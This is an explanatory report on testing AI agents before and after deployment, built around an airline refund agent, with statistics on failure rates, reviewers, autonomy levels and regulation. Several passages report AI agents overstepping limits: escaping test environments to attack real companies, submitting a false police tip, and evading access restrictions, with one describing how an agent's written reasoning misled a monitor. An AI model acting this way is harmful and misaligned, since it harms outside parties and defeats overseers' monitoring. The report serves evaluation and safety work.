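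Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic largely accepted such statements as what its models believed. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single tool results from the incident, without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Making the evidence clearer in the original trajectory hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

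Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training tasks are simulations. If so, behaviour in an obviously fake test, good or bad, is poor evidence of how a model will act in real use. Testers need situations in which the agent has reason to think its actions matter.

That is hard to arrange safely, as Anthropic found when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Chance alone would move these rates by no more than about eight points. But in every harmful run the model said the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was right. The test also used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often the newer models would do the same to a real company, and more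 runs of the test wouldn't help.

Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the problem because none combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one that does. OpenAI also added a test after its models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The new test gives models a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence about one known kind of failure, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

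The incidents also show that testing agents in depth can itself be dangerous. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and the models had none of the released versions' cyber safeguards, because testers wanted to see what the models could do. Long runs, powerful tools and disabled safeguards make a test more informative, but they also give an agent more opportunity to do harm. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such events are very rare per run, but a developer that conducts hundreds of millions of runs should expect some.

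Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But an agent with no connection to the outside world has more reason to think that nothing is real. For the sake of realism, Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

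An airline can get most of the realism without the danger by testing its refund agent on a copy of the booking database with realistic records and a payment system that looks genuine but moves no money. The test environment should contain no passwords for the real systems and no network route to them, so that the airline isn't relying on the agent to obey an instruction to stay out.

### Reading trajectories and replaying real work

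Reading trajectories can reveal many of these problems, including wrong answer keys, shortcuts and agents that remark on being in a test. It can also show differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 airline tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. An airline choosing between them on pass^5 alone could have picked the agent much more likely to give in to a customer pressing for a refund.

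Staff can't read everything, so they might start with the steps that change the database. These were only 14% to 18% of the steps in the trajectories that Cuadron and colleagues analysed. On the airline tasks, each change that was extra or missing relative to the reference solution cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model, while an extra or missing lookup cut them by 4% to 19%. This difference is partly due to the grading, because the grader compares databases and a wrong change nearly always makes them differ. But these are also the steps that cost the airline money. Staff who read only those steps would still miss an agent that misleads a customer without changing her booking.

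An agent's written reasoning can mislead a model that reads its transcripts. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent had written so convincingly that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it only the instructions, the tool calls and their results. The reasoning had the opposite effect in the research model's incident, which the monitor caught only because the model had written about the harm it caused. When shown the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. Testers who use such a monitor should therefore run it both with and without the reasoning.

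Replaying real work avoids the artificial scenarios that models most easily recognise as tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier agents. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. These counts depend on the monitor that raises the flags, and OpenAI's staff may give agents different tasks than its customers do.

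An airline's own records would represent its customers better, but conversations are harder to replay than coding tasks. If the new agent asks a question that the old one didn't, the records contain no answer, so a simulated customer has to supply one. The records also contain little about people who gave up on the old agent after one message, and these may be the customers it served worst.

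## Matching the amount of testing to the autonomy granted

An airline could have a clerk approve each refund before an AI agent issues it, or it could let the same agent issue refunds all weekend and have the clerk read the log on Monday. The agent would make the same mistakes either way, but many more would reach customers under the second arrangement, so the airline needs more evidence before choosing it.

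### What autonomy consists of

The damage an agent can do depends on how many actions it takes and how long it works between checks. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and staff audit its work every two weeks. It will handle about 4,700 requests between audits, so a new fault that affects one request in 100 could give about 47 customers the wrong result before anyone looks. Long gaps between checks can also mean longer tasks, on which agents fail more often.

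A late check is useful only if the agent's action can still be undone. Staff who find a wrongly refused refund after two weeks can still pay it, but they may be unable to restore a seat that the airline has since sold. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how easy they are to undo. The classes range from reading and drafting, through messaging customers, to moving money and changing who has access to a system. The paper is a working draft backed by MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and Hsu once led the US agency that supervises national banks.

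The tools and data an agent can reach limit the worst it can do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, separates this reach, which it calls the action-space, from the agent's freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. One of its examples is a software agent that can search and read any file without asking but can't change anything. That agent has more freedom but less reach than another in the framework, which can edit files and browse the web but needs a person's approval at each step.

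Hsu and colleagues point out that, judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads records is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. They add that sensitive data can change that judgement, because a read-only agent can still leak customers' records.

### A published scale and its limits

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role the user keeps. The table applies them to refunds, with a clerk as the user.

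| Level | User's role | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk handles the case and asks the agent to look up the insurance |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the case, and the clerk can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the case and asks the clerk about an unclear doctor's letter |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks the clerk only to sign off refunds above a set amount |
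| 5 | Observer | The agent issues every refund, and the clerk can read the log or switch it off |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capability. For example, an airline can run a very capable agent at level 1. IMDA adapted the scale for its framework, which uses four levels and omits the consultant level.

The scale is easy to understand, but an airline can't decide how much testing to do from the level alone, because the level doesn't reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. An agent that sorts lost-property emails and an agent that issues refunds could both be at level 5. One agent can also work at several levels, for example by cancelling day-old bookings on its own but asking a clerk about insurance claims.

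Who the user is also matters. In the mock airline, the customer has to say yes before the agent cancels her ticket, so she could count as an approver. Her approval helps prevent the agent from cancelling the wrong flight, but it does nothing to prevent an improper refund, because she wants the money.

People may also fail to do the job that an autonomy level gives them. Hsu and colleagues address this in their scale, which runs from T0, where the agent can only make suggestions, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. At T2, a person approves every important action, and the approval log has to show that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the reviewers approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and call on a person only when they are unsure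 or meet a defined hazard.

### How much testing a reviewer saves

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents should have to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. When a programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions, a bad one is annoying but not dangerous, and they think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite being unreliable. But when an agent's output is the final action, every failure has real effects. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

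Even as an assistant, such an agent is useful only if people catch enough of its mistakes. At 10,000 refunds a month, it would make 1,000 mistakes, and a clerk who caught 90% of them would miss 100. The airline might accept those 100 if most were clumsy messages, but not if they were payments to the wrong people.

An airline can use the same reasoning to work out how much testing it needs. Suppose the agent handles *N* requests a month and makes a serious error in a share *p* of them, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors in time. The average number that get through each month is *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*). If the airline can tolerate *L* of them a month, the highest acceptable failure rate is:

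*p* = *L* / (*N* × (1 − *c*))

Since it takes about 3/*p* clean runs to show that a failure rate is below *p*, the number of runs needed is:

*n* ≈ 3 × *N* × (1 − *c*) / *L*

The table gives the results for 10,000 refunds a month and one uncaught serious error.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
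| 50% | 0.02% | 14,977 |
| No reviewer | 0.01% | 29,956 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors therefore saves the airline about 27,000 test runs. A reviewer who checks only a random half of the refunds saves much less, because they catch 45% of all errors and the airline would still need about 16,500 clean runs.

These figures rest on the same assumptions as the rule of three, including that the test requests are realistic and differ from one another, and that the grader notices every serious error. One error a month is also an average, so if errors occur independently, about a quarter of months would have two or more. An airline that wanted 95% of months to have no serious errors would need about 20 times as many runs, or roughly 58,000 with the reviewer and 580,000 without.

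The formula also uses a fixed catch rate for the reviewer, although the actual rate depends on the kind of error. A clerk who sees the booking next to the proposed refund will probably notice that the ticket has no insurance. If the agent has misread a doctor's letter and the clerk sees only the agent's summary, the clerk has no way to notice. Suppose the clerk catches every insurance error and no misread letters. The catch rate is 90% if one error in ten is a misread letter, but 50% if a new model makes both kinds of error equally often. The airline would then have five uncaught errors a month instead of one, even though the agent's failure rate hadn't changed.

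### When reviewers tire

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the clerk would see about ten serious errors among 10,000 refunds a month. Checking each refund for one minute would take 167 hours, roughly a full-time job, and nearly all of that time would be spent on refunds with nothing wrong. Hsu and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people who supervise a competent automated system tend to become slow, disengaged and quick to approve.

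If the clerk's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, uncaught errors rise from one a month to five. With a very good reviewer, even a smaller drop can have a larger proportional effect, since a fall from 99% to 90% multiplies uncaught errors by ten.

Improving the agent can even increase the number of uncaught errors. Suppose a new model halves the failure rate to 0.05%. The clerk, who now sees an error only once in 2,000 refunds, relaxes and catches 70% of errors instead of 90%. Uncaught errors then rise from 1 a month to 1.5.

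The airline should therefore test its reviewers as well as its agent. IMDA advises firms to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. But a low override rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean the agent is good or nobody is reading its proposals. Hsu and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which the firm occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, records whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the action before it takes effect.

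This kind of test takes little work. A clerk who catches 90% of errors would catch 29 planted errors in a row less than 5% of the time, so catching all 29 is good evidence that a clerk's true rate is higher. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, including the misread letters, and the airline has to repeat the test because clerks' attention fades.

If reviewers keep failing, the airline may be better off without them. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent that works without approval can be safer than one that depends on an inattentive person, provided that software reliably stops it in a safe state when something goes wrong. The airline would then have to meet the 0.01% limit by testing, or reduce what the agent can do.

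### Widening permission in stages

An airline can reduce its review of an agent in stages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into service, much as aircraft systems have to meet certification requirements before they fly. The table divides that move into smaller steps, with pass marks that the airline could derive from its tolerance of one error a month.

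| Stage | What the agent does | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Serves simulated customers on a copy of the database | 2,995 different requests with no serious error |
| Shadow operation | Decides real cases alongside staff, but changes nothing | A month of real requests with no serious error |
| Approval of each action | Serves real customers, and a clerk approves each refund | About 33,300 proposals with no serious error found, and 29 of 29 planted errors caught |
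| Wider freedom | Issues some refunds alone | Separate marks for each further kind of refund |

In the sandbox, testers can include rare and difficult cases without risk, but only those they think of. Shadow operation adds requests that nobody thought of, such as a refund for a passenger who has died. It can't fully test the agent's conversations, because staff, not the agent, talk to the customer. Staff also need to read some of the cases where they and the agent agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

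The approval stage tests the whole service with real customers, and the test data comes from work the airline has to do anyway. The airline needs 33,300 proposals, which take about three months and ten days at 10,000 refunds a month. It would need only 29,956 if the clerk, who acts as the grader here, caught every error, but the clerk misses a tenth of them. If the clerk caught only half, the airline would need about 60,000 proposals, or six months' work.

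An agent needs a failure rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. An airline that can't wait could let the agent decide fewer refunds on its own, which raises the acceptable failure rate per refund.

Hsu and colleagues advise firms to set the minimum results before the runs begin. They also let a single failed safety requirement block approval, however high the agent's average score. Without a fixed rule, a team eager to launch can keep retesting until the agent passes by luck. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an error. If the team makes ten attempts, with small edits in between that don't reduce the failure rate, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

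Passing one stage is imperfect evidence that an agent will do well at the next. People who want to cheat the airline may try harder once they discover that no clerk reads their letters. The first refunds to go out without a clerk's review should therefore be those where a mistake is least likely or easiest to fix, such as refunds for cancellations within 24 hours of booking, where code can check the date.

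IMDA recommends widening access gradually by user, tool and system. Its framework describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only GovTech's own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tool servers. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and had testers attack its safeguards. It then began to extend access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow. The case study describes the controls GovTech added between phases but doesn't mention any test scores the agents had to reach.

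### Graded safety levels in other industries

Other industries have linked evidence to risk for decades. The safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that a plant needs only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails when needed. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

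| Level | Allowed probability of failure per use | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as below one in 100,000, which is the strictest end of the range.

The limit for the refund agent with a reviewer matches the upper end of SIL 3, and the limit without one matches the upper end of SIL 4. The limits are this strict because of the number of refunds, not because a bad refund is as serious as an explosion. A plant may need its emergency shut-off once in several years, while the airline handles 10,000 refunds a month, so even a modest tolerance for errors requires a very low failure rate per refund. Engineers who aim for SIL 4 don't rely on trials alone, because the standard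 also sets requirements for how they design and check the system.

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on the rate of more severe failures. For large aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in ten million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. An airline could set limits for its AI agent in the same way, with one for misleading messages, a stricter one for improper refunds and a much stricter one for cancelling a whole flight's bookings. A single limit would be too strict for the messages or too lenient for the cancellations.

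The levels of driving automation, on which Hsu and colleagues based their tiers, describe what the car does and who takes over when it can't continue. They don't measure reliability, so a higher level doesn't mean the car crashes less.

Others, including Hsu and colleagues, grade the evidence, as the Common Criteria do for security products. At level 1, a firm compiles a description of its agent from documents and settings without running it. At level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment, and at level 3, a qualified outsider runs the tests. They assess four parts of the claim separately (the agent's autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and its safeguards), and the overall level is the lowest of the four. Even if outsiders have tested the safeguards, the overall level therefore stays low if nobody has tested whether the reviewers pay attention.

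### What official guidance asks for

Singapore launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA published a revised version in May. IMDA advises firms to test agents at scale, on varied data, to find rare behaviour, especially where it could do serious harm. It also recommends running tests several times, with small changes to the inputs, to check that the results are stable, but doesn't specify how many runs to do.

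IMDA gives more detail on judging risk and adjusting human oversight. Its risk factors include how well a task tolerates errors, whether the agent can change data or only read it, how easily people can undo its actions, and how freely it plans its own work. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. An airline could use these factors to rank its agents by risk, but would still have to decide how many test runs each rank needs.

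*How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, advises evaluators to identify the relevant risks, then calibrate the extent of testing and the pass thresholds to the system. The institute adapted this process from IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines that draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

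The kit that followed in October is for agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that begins with identifying risks and designing tests. According to Chee, testers also analyse activity logs and check that safeguards work. His account does not cover how many runs to do. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, advised on the kit, which includes case studies on adapting tests to different uses. On the day of the launch, IMDA announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others.

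Singapore's guidance may change again soon. A week before the launch, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for increasingly autonomous agents.

In the United States, NIST's draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2) let testers choose the number of trials per task, mainly by weighing cost against uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted in March, Rabanser and colleagues urge NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also propose that testers state whether a result is meant for an agent that assists a person or one that works alone.

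The comment cites the Princeton study's five runs per task as an example. Five runs are enough to expose an agent that often changes its decision, but an airline would still need to test its agent on many more tasks before letting it work alone.

Hsu and colleagues link repetition to risk most clearly. They call for repeated runs of every agent, with the number set in its test plan, and for more runs where results vary or mistakes would do more harm. Their profile is only a proposal, but US banks have little official guidance to use in its place. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk.

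One fixed number of test runs would suit few firms, because the right number depends on how many requests a firm handles, how many errors it can tolerate and what share of errors its reviewers catch. Regulators could instead require each firm to state those three figures and show that it runs enough tests for them. An examiner could then challenge an implausible catch rate without rerunning the tests.

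### Restricting the agent instead

Thirty thousand realistic requests are expensive to write and grade, so it may be cheaper to limit what the agent can do. A cancellation tool that enforces the refund policy in code protects against fraud and reduces the testing needed. If the code settles 95% of requests, only 500 a month depend on the model's judgement. The airline can tolerate an error in one of those 500, so it needs about 1,500 test runs without an error if no one reviews the agent's decisions. If a clerk reviews the 500 and catches 90% of the errors, about 150 runs are enough. At five minutes each, those reviews would take about 42 hours a month.

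This covers only improper refunds. Code can't check which of two flights the customer meant, so the agent could still cancel the wrong one in any of the 10,000 cases. The airline could reduce the harm by holding the seat for a few hours and sending the customer a message that lets her undo the cancellation.

Dayos, a company that automates office software, restricted its own agent in this way. According to IMDA's framework, Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security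 changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rates, so it shows that the arrangement is practical but not whether it is safe.

Many firms seem to have made a similar choice. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of the agents in service took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world*, an IBM speaker at an event in Singapore described most clients in the region as keen on agents that carry out several steps and call tools, but said they were limiting the agents' autonomy.

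Individual users tend to loosen their control of agents over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so many had probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for code, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version. It works less well for refunds, because a clerk who interrupts after the payment is too late to stop it.

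Restrictions can also make human review more effective. GovTech found that constant approval requests were tiring its developers, so it let them run their agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval. The developers could then save their attention for the commands that still needed it.

Large firms may have no practical alternative to restricting their agents. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a single platform, and no bank could test each of those agents thousands of times. They propose that a firm set a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do, enforce it in software, and have testers try to break it. A single agent that exceeds the ceiling disproves the claim that none can. If the ceiling holds, it limits the damage every agent can do, but it doesn't show whether any of them does its job well.

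The restrictions also need testing, although this usually takes less work. Knovel Engineering, one of the newly accredited testers, examined whether an internal agent at the property company City Developments would reveal data that a user was not authorised to see. Its testers used seven accounts and covered four areas of the business. They asked indirect questions over several turns, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Testers need few repeats for a limit enforced by ordinary software, but many for a rule that exists only in the model's instructions, because the model may follow it in one run and ignore it in the next. For OpenClaw, the program that booked the gym classes, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" its instructions.

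An agent can also do harm with actions it is allowed to take. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it included personal details that the application didn't need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on all the information it had. Removing its permission to fill in the form would have made the agent useless. The testers found the problem by checking what it wrote.

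## Testing again after release and after every change

Suppose the refund agent has passed its 2,995 runs and now serves customers. The result applies only to the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and mix of requests used in those runs. If any of these changes, the airline's evidence comes from a different setup than the one it now runs.

### What makes a result out of date

| Change | Example | Does the airline know? | What to test again |
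|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the old version | Yes | Everything that depends on the model's judgement |
| The provider's servers | The provider stores the model at lower precision to save money | Usually not | A few dozen tasks every day |
| Scaffold | An engineer shortens the instructions | Yes | Everything that depends on the model's judgement |
| Tools | The booking system returns dates in a new format | Only if the other team mentions it | Every task that uses the tool, with and without faults |
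| Permissions | The agent may refund $500 instead of $100 | Yes | Attacks and the most expensive errors |
| Customers | A storm brings thousands of weather claims | Often too late | The kinds of request that have become common |

The last row can matter even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the agent fails 0.1% of simple cancellations and 4% of weather claims. If one request in 20 is a weather claim, it fails about 0.3% of requests overall. In a week when half the requests are weather claims, it fails about 2%. An airline that has kept separate failure rates for each kind of request can calculate this without new tests. It needs those only for kinds of request it has never tested.

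Changes to the model are harder to predict. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The programs may have been just as good, but software that ran them directly would have stopped working.

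The same paper's first version reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the Princeton researchers, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither could really do the task. The update had changed the model's default answer more than its ability. Such a change would still matter to an airline, because a refund agent whose default switched from refusing to approving would grant refunds it used to refuse.

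An agent can also get worse when its model stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of Claude's answers. During the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong type of server. Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An airline can ask its provider for a fixed, dated version of a model, which prevents unexpected upgrades but wouldn't have prevented these faults.

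### Telling a real decline from noise

Software engineers use regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, running each test once isn't enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that most existing tools measure how good an agent is, not whether it has become worse.

The airline needs a fixed set of tasks, several runs of each, and a rule for what counts as a decline. It should run the old and new agents at the same time so that a slow booking system isn't mistaken for a fault in the new model. It should also compare results task by task, because a higher average can hide declines on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's model improved by more than 14 points on banking support but got worse at 28 of the 104 tasks.

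Looking at each task separately, however, produces false alarms. Suppose the set has 50 tasks, and the agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time both before and after the change. If testers run each task ten times and flag any with seven or fewer successes, they will wrongly flag three or four tasks on average.

They can fix this by running each flagged task another 20 times and reporting a decline only if it succeeds 15 times or fewer. A task that still has a 90% success rate will fail this second check 4% of the time, so the airline would get about one false alarm in every seven changes. If a task's success rate has dropped to 60%, the two checks together will catch the drop 79% of the time. The procedure takes about 570 runs of the new agent.

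Once testers find a decline, they have to reproduce it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that this requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the parts of a run that vary, and that current testing software gives little help. An airline should therefore save each trajectory with every tool result and the exact version of each component.

### A test that stops early

Fixed regression tasks can show that the agent has become worse at something it used to do. To check the agent's overall failure rate, the airline needs fresh requests drawn at random from a large pool. Suppose the airline accepts a failure rate of 1% but wants to reject an agent that fails 3% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the first agent and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the second. With a test of fixed size, it needs about 520 runs and should reject the agent if ten or more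 fail.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a cheaper method during the Second World War. In Wald's sequential test, testers update a score after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A failure is three times as likely from the bad agent as from the good one, and a success is slightly less likely (0.97 against 0.99). After *f* failures and *g* successes, the score is:

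score = *f* × ln(0.03/0.01) + *g* × ln(0.97/0.99) = 1.099*f* − 0.0204*g*

Testers reject the agent if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and accept it if the score falls to −2.944. With no failures, acceptance takes 2.944/0.0204 = 144.3 successful runs, which rounds up to 145. Three failures in the first 20 runs bring the score to 3.296 − 0.347 = 2.949, just enough to reject the agent.

| Failures so far | Accept at run | Reject if the latest failure came by run |
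|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |
| 5 | 419 | 129 |

The test takes about 300 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 230 if it is 3%. An airline that changes its agent 50 times a year without making it worse would need about 15,000 runs instead of 26,000. The test saves the most runs when a change makes the agent much worse. If the new agent fails one request in five, the test will reject it within 20 runs about 79% of the time.

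An agent that fails about 2% of the time takes the longest to test, at more than 400 runs on average, and a test can by chance run well past 520. The airline should set a maximum in advance and decide what happens if the test reaches it. It should also keep the 1% and 3% limits fixed. If it only checks that each version is about as good as the last, ten declines of 0.2 percentage points each could raise the failure rate from 1% to 3% while every version passes its test.

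### Watching the agent in service

A new version can start with a small share of customers while the old one serves the rest. If 5% of the airline's 10,000 monthly requests go to the new agent, a fault that affects one request in ten will harm about 12 customers in the first week instead of about 230. The old agent also provides a comparison under the same conditions. If both fail more often that week, the cause is probably the customers or the booking system. The drawback is that the new agent needs about 18 days to handle the 299 requests that could rule out a 1% failure rate.

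After full release, staff can read a random sample of trajectories, say 20 a day, and score them as in Wald's test. Because continuous monitoring has no point at which they accept the agent, they reset the score to zero whenever it would go negative and raise an alarm when it reaches 2.944. Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart. At a steady 1% failure rate, the chart gives a false alarm about every 2,500 trajectories, or once in four months. If the rate jumps to 3%, it raises the alarm after about 180 trajectories on average, or nine days.

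Random samples are nearly useless for catching rare disasters. Staff who read 20 trajectories a day would wait an average of 500 days to see an error that occurs once in 10,000 refunds. The airline also needs automatic checks on every action that alert staff when, for example, the agent refunds an uninsured economy ticket or sends two payments to the same card.

After a misconfiguration let Anthropic's models reach and attack real systems during tests, the company built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

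Each failure found in service should become a new test. Testers save the state of the database, replay the case several times to see how often the agent gets it wrong, fix the cause and replay it again. If the agent used to fail in a fifth of replays, 14 correct replays in a row are reasonable evidence that the fix helped. Testers should also write variations of the case, because an engineer can make one customer's case pass without fixing the misunderstanding behind it. The resulting tests are good for catching old faults that return, but they are a poor basis for estimating the agent's failure rate because they come from cases that have already gone wrong.

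### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the agent by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

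The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". It is unclear how much of that time passed before Anthropic found it. Sizov's *Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents* (2026, in Ukrainian) says Anthropic discovered the tip during a review of the models' activity that began in July, so the company found it in past records rather than through live monitoring.

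The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-reading tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given.

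The tip did no harm, mostly because of someone else's spam filter. If a detective had spent time following it up, Anthropic could not have given that time back when it found out in October. A same-day alert would have let Anthropic withdraw the tip and rewrite the instructions before running the test on any more web pages. Ordinary errors also add up while they go unnoticed. If an update made the refund agent mishandle one request in 100, the airline would have wronged about 270 customers after 81 days, compared with three or four after one day. Anthropic also can't test its agents on the live web for now, because it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

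Searches of past records can also miss incidents. In its September assessment of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic said it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while preparing files for METR. A much larger search then passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review and found the same four incidents again. Finding all four known incidents offers limited reassurance, because it rules out only a catch rate below 47% at the usual 95% confidence level, and those four may have been easier to find because Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

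### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific official rules on repeating evaluations. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules, or a year later for models released before August 2025.

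The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. It covers only developers of the most advanced models, and only large-scale ("systemic") risks, so it places no duty on an airline. Before releasing a model, a developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risks and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously weakened. The code's examples of such reasons include further training, access to more tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests don't reflect real use.

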